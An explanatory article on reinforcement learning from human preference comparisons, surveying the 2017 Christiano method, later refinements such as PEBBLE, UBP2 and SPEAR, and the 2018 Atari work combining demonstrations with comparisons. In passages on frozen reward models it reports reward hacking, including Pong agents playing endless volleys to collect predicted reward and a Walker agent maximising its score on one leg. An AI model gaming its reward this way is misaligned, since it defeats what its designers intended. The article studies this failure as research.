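# Learning reward functions from human preference comparisons, and where it fails in sequential tasks

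## How a reward function is fitted to comparisons of behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains artificial agents for tasks that are hard to score with a program. People pick the better of two short pieces of an agent's behaviour. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from these choices to score behaviour, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to score highly. The method took its standard form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who used it to train agents to play video games and control simulated robots.

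### Sequential tasks and their rewards

In a sequential task, an agent acts over many steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and picks an action, such as a joystick movement. It picks actions using a policy, which is now usually a neural network. The sequence of observations and actions from one run is called a trajectory, and a short stretch of a trajectory is called a segment or clip. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also supplies a number after each step, called the reward. The rewards from a whole run add up to the return, and those from a segment add up to a partial return. The algorithm changes the policy by trial and error to raise the expected return. An action may increase the reward only hundreds of steps later, so the algorithm also has to determine which actions led to the result. This problem is known as credit assignment.

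Unlike games, most tasks don't come with a score, and writing a reward function for them is difficult. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person wanted.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, studied eleven practitioners on a much smaller task, tuning the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated craft that should touch down between two flags. Five worked without help and changed their weights 50 times on average. Agents trained on their final rewards touched the landing pad in 20% of runs. The other six also saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with an expert's choices between video clips.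 They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents touched the pad in 63% of runs. The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups were small, but tuning took a lot of work in both.

In a test task like this one, experimenters have a true reward, the score the agent is meant to maximise, and can hide it from the agent to see how well a substitute works. Outside test tasks, the user has an intention but no such score.

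### Learning by copying

People who cannot write a reward function for a task may still be able to demonstrate the task. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, takes a record of what a demonstrator observed and did, and fits a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the observation. It needs no reward and no trial and error. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), lists a small drone and a car that learned this way, the drone to fly down a forest trail and the car to drive on local roads.

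A policy that copies a demonstrator well can still fail, because errors compound. If the policy has a 1% chance of picking a wrong action at each step, the chance that a run of 100 steps contains no error is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. An error can also affect later steps, because it can take the agent into situations that the demonstrator never got into, where the policy has nothing to copy and the next error is more likely. In the extreme case, where the agent never recovers from its first error, an average run of 50 steps contains about 11 bad steps and an average run of 100 steps about 37, so doubling the length more than triples the number of bad steps.

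Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind. If the learner errs at a rate ε in the situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the extra loss over T steps can be as high as T²ε. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, adding the answers to the data and training again. The extra loss then grows in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. This method requires an expert to be available throughout training.

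How much errors compound depends on the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reports that compounding is fairly mild when the agent chooses from a list of discrete actions, and that a suitable loss function can sometimes remove it. Robots choose continuous quantities such as forces and angles. For these, the paper proves that if the expert and the copy are both smooth and deterministic, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself. More elaborate policies, including some that commit to several actions at a time, did better in the paper's simulations.

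The other standard failure of imitation is that the policy copies the demonstrator's bad habits, which limits it to the demonstrator's level. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from the demonstrations and optimises that. It typically has the same limit because it searches for a reward under which the demonstrations look nearly optimal, as Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

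Imitators do sometimes outperform their demonstrators. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a chess model only on game transcripts, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. It did this by playing its most probable move nearly every time. If players make different mistakes, the most probable move is usually one that most of them would play, not one player's error. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the errors must be uncorrelated, and describes a second route, in which specialists each contribute data from their own field. Neither route is available with a single mediocre demonstrator or a group that shares a weakness, so a model that imitates them cannot reliably outperform them.

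### Judging instead of doing

Brown and colleagues used ranked demonstrations to train agents that could outperform the demonstrators. Their method fits a reward function that gives higher returns to higher-ranked demonstrations, then trains an agent on that function. On Atari games and simulated robots, the agents often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration they had to learn from. Without a ranking, a reward of zero everywhere fits any set of demonstrations, because it makes all behaviour optimal. A single pair in which one demonstration ranks above the other excludes that reward, because it would give both the same return. Rankings also provide information about what makes behaviour better, which an agent can use to improve on all the demonstrations.

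Comparing behaviours also takes less skill than demonstrating them. The 2021 survey gives the analogy of a sports coach, who can give useful feedback to athletes whose performance the coach could never match. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) considered a swarm of robots whose target behaviour exists only at the level of the group. The expert could neither write a reward for the individual robot nor show it what to do, but could still rank what the robots did. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) orders the options by the expertise they require, from most to least: attaching a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and saying which of two attempts is better.

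Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, though they accept that this could turn out false. Where it holds, the user decides what to achieve and the algorithm works out how, including credit assignment. They note that when a task's only outcome is a yes or no, checking the answer may take as much work as finding it, but they expect evaluation to be easier again once the user also asks for an explanation. The assumption is important because everything the agent learns about its goal comes from the user's evaluations.

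People are asked to compare clips rather than grade them because, as Christiano and colleagues found, they give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A seven out of ten in the morning may not mean the same as a seven in the afternoon. But *Programming by Feedback* describes problems with comparisons too. At the start of training, all attempts look equally hopeless, and towards the end, both candidates are good and people easily misrank them.

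### From choices to a reward function

The reward model r gives a number to every pair of observation and action. The score of a clip A with k steps is the sum

R(A) = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(oₖ, aₖ).

A formula then has to connect these sums with what people choose. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

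Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R(A)) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger gap moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, predicting who wins from the difference between two players' ratings.

Fitting the model means choosing the r that makes people's choices most probable. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the person's choice, summed over all comparisons.

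Suppose clip A has a summed score of 2.0 and clip B has a summed score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.82. If the person prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70. If the person calls the clips equally good, the label counts half for each, and the loss is the average of the two, about 0.95.

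The slope of the loss determines how much each comparison changes the model. If the model gives a probability of 0.82 that the person picks A, the upward pull on A's score is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 when the person does so, and the downward pull is 0.82 when the person picks B. Surprising choices therefore change the model most, including labelling mistakes on easy pairs. To limit the effect of such mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss on a single comparison can't exceed about 3.0. Without this correction, a mistake on two clips whose scores differ by 10 points would produce a loss of 10.

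The label does not identify which moment of the clip determined the preference. The loss depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards in each clip, so its gradient is the same for the reward at every step in a clip. The network can learn which steps matter only because some kinds of step appear repeatedly in preferred clips and others do not.

Comparisons between clips of equal length also do not determine the reward's zero point. Adding 5 to the reward at every step raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. This is harmless in a task of fixed length, but if the agent can end a run early, a reward that is positive at every step encourages it to prolong the run, and one that is negative at every step encourages it to quit.

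Whether comparisons reveal the scale of the reward depends on how people make errors. If people always chose the clip with the higher true score, the true reward and its double would explain their choices equally well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, doubling the scores in the example raises the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.95, so enough repeated comparisons would show which scale fits. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons with exactly this kind of noise determine the scale and, if clips of different lengths are allowed, the zero point too. Noisy judges are then more informative than perfect ones, because their error rate shows how far apart the scores of two clips are. The result depends heavily on the noise having precisely the assumed form. With real people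 and a finite set of labels, neither the scale nor the zero point is reliable, and Christiano and colleagues adjusted the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on them.

### The training loop

In the 2017 method, a program cuts pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's trajectories. A person picks the better clip or judges the two equal or incomparable, and incomparable pairs are dropped. The method repeatedly fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy using the model's predictions instead of a reward from the environment. These processes all run at the same time. Because the model scores every step without human input, people judge less than 1% of what the agent does.

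Some pairs are more useful to ask about than others, so Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

People need to keep comparing new clips during training because the agent's behaviour changes. A reward model fitted to early clips has learned to distinguish clumsy behaviour from slightly less clumsy behaviour. As the policy improves, it produces behaviour unlike anything that people have compared. This gap between the behaviour the model was fitted to and the behaviour it has to score is called distribution shift. An agent trained by imitation has much the same problem after its first mistake. New comparisons can close the gap, but a frozen reward model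 gets none while the agent trains, so the agent may find behaviour that the model overrates. Getting a high learned reward through behaviour that is poor by the true reward is known as reward hacking.

### Earlier work and present use

Most of the loop is older than 2017. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot show a behaviour and an expert rank it against earlier ones. The robot then estimated the expert's preferences and used the estimate to build new candidates. They tested this on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) combined preference learning with reinforcement learning in a different way. *APRIL* later chose each behaviour to show by how useful the expert's answer was likely to be, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough for two small problems, driving a car up a hill and a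 simulated cancer treatment. *Programming by Feedback* added a model of the user's own errors. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013) taught robot arms from users' improvements to the movements the arms proposed, which did not have to be the best possible.

These systems used simple scoring functions. In *APRIL*, the score was a weighted sum of the fractions of time a robot spent in different states of its sensors and motors. The expert also had to watch whole trajectories, which is tiring and makes mistakes more likely. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked about short segments instead, but according to Christiano and colleagues, they tested the idea with answers simulated from their own model of the user. The 2017 work combined short segments with Akrour's loop and replaced the hand-built features with deep networks.

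Muslimani and colleagues say in a January 2026 paper that most methods in the field still follow this recipe closely, adding only ways to use fewer labels or train the policy better. They propose a different loss function, based on how often the learned reward ranks a pair the same way the human does. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, it produced more distinct driving styles than the cross-entropy loss did. Developers of chatbots fit the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of replies. For much of mathematics and programming, they no longer need a human judge because a program can check the final answer or run tests, and the result serves as the reward, but no such test exists for driving style.

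## Atari games and simulated robots trained from short clips, 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. All fifteen came with a reward function, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. The robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and included balancing a pole on a cart and making legged robots run. The games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

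### The judges and their instructions

Most of the human judges were contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. They read a short description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, spending an average of 3 to 5 seconds on each pair. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

Before judging a game, contractors played it for five minutes. They were instructed to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only what they saw in the clip and ignoring how the agent had got there or how many lives it had left. This brought their judgments closer to the assumption behind the Bradley-Terry formula, which scores a clip by adding up the rewards inside it.

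The instructions for the robots were more specific. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to break near-ties by its height. These instructions closely matched the true reward, so the experiments tested whether comparisons can convey a known goal to an agent. They provide less evidence about goals that the judges have only vaguely in mind.

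### Three processes running at once

Training the agent, judging clips and fitting the reward model all happened at the same time, so the reward changed while the agent was learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient algorithms, which learn from fresh experience and tolerate a changing reward fairly well.

People gave more labels early in training than later. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons were between clips of an untrained policy, and in the Atari games the first 500 were. After that, people labelled fewer comparisons per hour, about half as many once training had run twice as long. The early labels gave the agent a usable reward from the start, and the later ones covered behaviour it had only just learned. On Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old comparisons of clumsy play would not outweigh the new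 ones.

An Atari run lasted 50 million steps. People judged 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which add up to 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the run.

### Three reward models and a choice of questions

The system used an ensemble of three reward models. Christiano and colleagues put the models' outputs on a common scale and averaged them to get the agent's reward. For each model, they held back about 37% of the comparisons to check for overfitting, which occurs when a model memorises its training data and predicts new cases badly.

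The program chose questions by drawing ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and keeping those on which the models' predictions had the highest variance. Suppose the three models give clip A a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being preferred. Their predictions differ widely, so a person's answer will correct at least one of them. If all three give A a 0.5 chance, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair. The models rate the two clips about equally good, and a person's choice would be close to random.

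In the worked example of the previous section, the model gave a probability of 0.82 that the person would prefer clip A. With the assumed 10% of random answers, this becomes

0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79.

The loss when the person picks clip B falls from 1.70 to about 1.54. Christiano and colleagues thought real judges make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the answer is.

### Removing hints about the task

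In the standard version of these tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over or the player dies, which reveals part of the goal. A reward that is positive at every step encourages an agent to prolong the run, so an untrained reward model that happened to give positive rewards could train a robot to stay upright before anyone had expressed a preference for standing.

Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the episode endings. In the robot tasks, the run continued after a fall, and the true reward included a penalty for falling that the agent had to learn from comparisons. The Atari games still restarted, but the agent got no signal when it lost a life or a game. The researchers also blacked out the score, the speedometer in Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, because a reward model could have learned to predict reward from them.

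The original robot rewards penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues also dropped this penalty, because people can't see torques in a video. This made the test easier, since the remaining goal contained only things that a judge could observe.

### Results on the robot tasks

The experimenters compared three groups of agents. One learned from human labels, and another from synthetic labels, which a program produced by comparing the true rewards of the two clips in each pair. The third learned directly from the true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

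With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which makes credit assignment easier. The conference version of the 2017 paper adds two other possible explanations, a change in the relative scale of the rewards and the bonus the algorithm gave for varied actions.

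Human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful on every task except Ant, which used a simulated four-legged robot. On Ant, human labels did clearly better. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was cruder and helped the agent less.

Each result from human labels comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably with the random seed, so a small gap between human and synthetic labels on one task means little. One contractor labelling Hopper also departed from the schedule, which made progress on that task irregular, and an author supplied the labels for two of the eight tasks. The finding that human labels work about as well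 as synthetic ones, or somewhat worse, is more reliable because it recurs across many tasks.

### Results on the Atari games

The games were harder, and the results varied much more. The contractors gave 5,500 labels per game. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. In Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic labels eventually got the agent near that level, but more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent never reached that level with synthetic labels, although it improved a lot. It often passed the first level of Space Invaders, and it scored 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

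In most games, human labels worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues say the gap may be explained by labelling mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling. When many labels arrive at once, they all cover the same brief phase of the agent's behaviour.

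In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Training on synthetic labels eventually worked, so the human judgments were probably the cause. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. In Breakout, the agent fell short even with synthetic labels, so human error can't fully explain that result. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) reported that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout, which is too harsh a description of the runs with synthetic labels.

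In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human preferences outperformed A3C, the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in the comparison. The player drives a car and scores by overtaking others. An untrained agent steering randomly almost never does this, so it learns very little from the score at first. Contractors tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing a car, so the agent could learn from their labels much earlier. It did about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm, so the labels made up for a weakness of A3C that not every algorithm had.

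### A backflip without a reward function

The researchers also taught Hopper to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, by answering about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time while a person judged clips. The researchers then spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied backward rotation by terms for height, speed and sliding. This reward also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one.

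The same method produced two other behaviours. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

The evidence for these three behaviours is weaker than for the benchmark tasks. The researchers provided the labels themselves and judged success by watching videos because they had no true reward to check against. Videos can be misleading, as OpenAI found with a simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

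Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. They concluded that cutting the number of labels further would soon bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much as labelling. That conclusion depends on judges who need little training. If only a specialist could judge the task, labels would still make up most of the cost.

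### What happened when parts were missing

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used synthetic labels, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per game, so none of the differences in performance come from careless human judges.

In these tests, choosing questions by disagreement had mixed results. Clips were clearly better than single frames. On the robot tasks, the agent would have needed far more comparisons of single frames to do equally well. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. People also need a moment to understand any clip, so cutting it below a second or two saved them hardly any time. The experimenters chose roughly the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to the clip.

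The experimenters also replaced comparisons with scores. A program gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, even though the scores were perfectly consistent. Rewards on these tasks varied widely in size, which made the exact numbers hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the model to rank two clips correctly. On Atari, where the experimenters had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was better overall.

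In the most important test, the reward model learned only from comparisons labeled at the beginning of training, then stayed frozen while the agent trained on it. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The agent probably falls into endless volleys in Pong because a beginner misses most balls and rarely scores. Early clips therefore contain evidence that returning the ball is better than missing it, but little evidence that winning the point is better still. Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model trained this way captures only part of the true reward, and Leike, Martic and Legg describe the result as reward hacking. During an endless volley, the agent keeps collecting predicted reward for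 good returns while the real score does not change.

Every label in this experiment was correct, so better judges would not have prevented the volleys. Preventing them required labels on the agent's later play. If people or a program had kept comparing clips, they could have ranked the agent's first winning shot above another return.

### Reusing experience with PEBBLE

Policy gradient algorithms like those used in 2017 learn from fresh experience and then discard it, so they need a lot of it. They also need many labels, because the agent's behaviour keeps changing as it trains. Off-policy algorithms store old experience and reuse it, but they are awkward to combine with a learned reward because many of the stored rewards come from earlier versions of the reward model.

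*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by recalculating the reward of everything in the store after each update to the reward model. It also added a period of exploration without human input at the start of training, when all attempts look equally bad to a judge. During this period, the agent receives a temporary reward for reaching states that differ from those it has already visited, so the clips already show varied and more coherent movement when people begin to judge them.

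Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with their own updated version of the 2017 method on three simulated walking and running tasks, with ten runs each and synthetic labels. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The 2017 method did not match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, recalculating the stored rewards and exploring first both helped. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like open doors and press buttons.

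Researchers later taught Hopper a backflip with 50 human comparisons, whereas the 2017 work used about 900. This is more a demonstration than a measurement, because the researchers judged the flips themselves in both cases and the flips had no common score. Human judgment can also add what a reward function misses. An agent called Walker, trained on the benchmark's own reward, got the maximum score while using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

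### Choosing better questions

PEBBLE did not settle whether it helps to select which pairs of clips people compare. Lee and colleagues tried random pairs, pairs on which the ensemble's predictions differed, and pairs for which the predicted probability that one clip would be preferred was closest to one half. Both selective methods did better than random choice for the four-legged robot, but neither helped on two simpler tasks.

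One reason may be that a question can improve the reward model without helping the agent, for example when the clips show behaviour the agent has given up. Hu, Li and colleagues found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that questions chosen to improve the reward model overall often gave the agent little help. They got more from each label by matching the questions to the current policy. The 2017 system already did some of this by drawing its candidate clips from the agent's latest behaviour.

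*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changes how the agent acts so that its clips are more informative. The agent learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. Before each move, it simulates hundreds of action sequences and scores each by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is higher where ensembles of models disagree about the reward, the next state or the long-term value. The agent carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and plans again. The system then requests labels for pairs of clips that combine a high predicted preference with disagreement between the reward models. Once the labels run out, the agent stops planning and follows its learned policy.

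On ten Meta-World tasks with synthetic labels, UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over the whole of training, against 61% to 63% for three other methods. This average reflects how fast a method learns as well as how good its final result is. Without its special method of choosing questions, UBP2 averaged 69%. UBP2 was less successful when the agent had to learn from camera images. On one of two such tasks, it did about as well as a version without the uncertainty bonuses, and on the other it did worse than simpler methods that do no planning.

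These tests allowed from 500 labels for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering a nail. Even with that many, the hammering agent averaged only 30% success over training. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, labeling 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours.

Ensemble disagreement remains the most common way to choose questions by uncertainty, according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). For reward functions with few parameters, researchers can do better by calculating how much the answer to each question is expected to reveal about the reward, but that calculation is hard for a large neural network. For language models, it is unclear whether choosing questions helps at all. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selected pairs of replies with random pairs, using the same number of labels for each, and found that the random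 pairs were hard to beat.

### Giving the easy questions to a machine

Other recent work reduces human effort by using a second model to make some or all of the comparisons. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model that measures how well an image matches a phrase such as "open the door". This model labels a pair in under a hundredth of a second, but it is too unreliable to train a robot on its own. The system therefore compares each label with the reward model's prediction. If the two roughly agree, it keeps the label. If they disagree very strongly, it treats the label as wrong and reverses it. The cases in between are candidates for a more reliable judge, either a person or a much larger model.

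On Meta-World tasks, this method needed 50% to 80% fewer answers from the reliable judge than PEBBLE did for similar performance. The small model also improved as it learned from those answers, and the improvement carried over to related tasks. After learning one task, such as closing a window, the system matched PEBBLE on a related task with as few as 2,500 answers, compared with PEBBLE's 25,000.

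*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human judge completely with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. The model often declines to answer when two images look alike. When comparing images only 1 to 5 frames apart in a recording, five such models declined 76% of the time on average, and only 62% of the answers they did give were right. At 11 to 20 frames apart, they were right 97% of the time. The failures on similar images are a problem for the usual ways of choosing questions, because the pairs a reward model is least certain about often look the most alike. SPEAR therefore also predicts whether the judge can answer, and gives priority to questions that are both informative and answerable.

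Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated drawer-opening task, using a program that imitated how often the vision-language models declined to answer and made mistakes. The agents' final success rate was 14% when pairs were chosen at random, 21% when chosen for uncertainty, 70% when chosen for answerability, and 81% when chosen by both criteria. Human judges also have difficulty with clips that look alike, which may explain part of the disappointing record of uncertainty-based questions since 2017.

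The same system then trained a physical robot arm to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball. These tasks took 720, 660 and 500 comparisons respectively, similar to the 700 per simulated robot in 2017, and the vision-language model made all of them. It also wrote a rough starting reward for each task, based on distances between objects, so the arm did not have to learn everything from the comparisons. Someone still had to close the drawer by hand after each 50-step run, about 360 times over roughly 18,200 steps of training.

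## Repairing imitation in nine Atari games, 2018

Asking people better questions doesn't help if the agent never does anything worth comparing. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. An agent that moves at random almost never gets that far. Its clips all show the same aimless wandering, so a person comparing them can convey almost nothing about the need to fetch the key.

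Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, got around this by starting with an agent that had already learned to copy a human player, then using comparisons to correct it. Demonstrations take the agent to parts of the game that random play would not reach. Comparisons cover the situations the agent gets into when its copying errors compound, because the clips come from its own play. They can also help the agent play better than the demonstrator.

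Demonstrations convey information much faster than comparisons. A demonstrator picks one of 18 joystick actions about 15 times a second. An annotator compares about 750 pairs of clips an hour, and each choice carries at most one bit. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons provide a few hundred bits per hour.

### From a copy to a reward model

An expert game tester recorded three to nine demonstration runs of each game. At 15 steps a second, these runs total 12 to 84 minutes of play per game.

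The learning algorithm was deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD). A neural network estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value. Training makes the estimates consistent with the rewards that follow each action, both in the demonstrations and in the agent's own experience. To make the agent imitate the tester, training on the demonstrations also pushes the value of the tester's action at least 1 above the value of every other action. If the tester jumped, and the network's estimates are 2.0 for jumping and 1.5 for waiting, the gap is 0.5 too small and training widens it.

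The whole protocol runs as follows:

1. The policy trains on the demonstrations for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and gives out small random values, so the agent learns almost entirely by copying.
2. The copy plays the game. A program draws 500 pairs of clips from its play, each clip 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and an annotator compares them.
3. In some experiments, the program adds 1,000 comparisons of its own, which rank clips from the demonstrations above clips from the copy.
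4. The reward model trains on all these comparisons for 50,000 batches.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, now with rewards from the reward model.
6. The agent plays for 100,000 steps and learns from the reward model's scores. The annotator compares new pairs of clips from those steps, and the reward model trains on the enlarged collection. This step repeats 500 times, for 50 million steps in total.

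The policy needs two rounds of pretraining because the demonstrations contain actions but no rewards. The first round, in step 1, produces clips worth comparing, but it can't teach the agent the value of the tester's actions. After step 4, the reward model can score the demonstrations, and the second round, in step 5, uses those scores to make the value estimates meaningful.

Ibarz and colleagues simplified the 2017 method by using one reward model instead of three and picking pairs at random, because choosing them by ensemble disagreement had brought no improvement and slowed the updates. Their reward model also left out the agent's action and used only the last four observations, about a quarter of a second of play. Whenever the agent learned from stored experience, the program recomputed the rewards with the current reward model, as PEBBLE later did for simulated robots.

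### Labels that cost no human time

The automatic comparisons in step 3 assume that the tester plays better than an agent that has only just learned to copy. Each of the 500 initial pairs contains two clips of the agent's play. The program matches each clip with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the better one. This adds 1,000 labelled pairs to the annotator's 500, for a total of 1,500.

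These labels helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, the three games that Ibarz and colleagues had added because they are hard to explore. Points are rare in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, so two random clips usually contain none and the annotator rates them equal. The automatic labels always mark one clip as better, so the reward model can learn even from clips without points.

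The automatic labels made little difference in most other games, but they did harm in Breakout. Strong players knock a hole in the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears bricks by itself. The tester never did this, so the labels favoured a weaker style of play. Ibarz and colleagues also tried asking the annotator to compare pairs of demonstration clips with each other, but this changed nothing.

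### Four set-ups and their scores

The experiments compared four ways of training:

- imitation alone, with no comparisons
- comparisons alone, as in 2017 but with a different learning algorithm
- demonstrations and comparisons
- demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels

Every set-up except imitation ran with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, not counting the automatic ones. At 750 labels an hour, judging would take about nine hours for the largest set and an hour and a half for the smallest. Most labels were synthetic, and each experiment that used them ran three times. Human contractors provided labels only for the third set-up, in runs with 6,800 or 3,400 labels.

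Ibarz and colleagues say in their summary that combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation in 7 of the 9 games, even with about 1,000 comparisons. Their detailed results differ slightly. The combination beat imitation in 8 games, all except Private Eye, and in 6 of those it did so in every condition.

The table shows the tester's average score, the agent's score with 6,800 synthetic labels plus the automatic ones, and the score of the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

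| Game | Tester | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues call the agents superhuman in Pong and Enduro, but the human tester they were compared with played both games poorly. In Pong, the tester lost by 8 points on average and at best drew, while the agent won by 19 points out of a possible 21. The agent also beat the tester's average in Breakout, but Ibarz and colleagues don't count that game as superhuman, and the agent's scores varied a lot from run to run.

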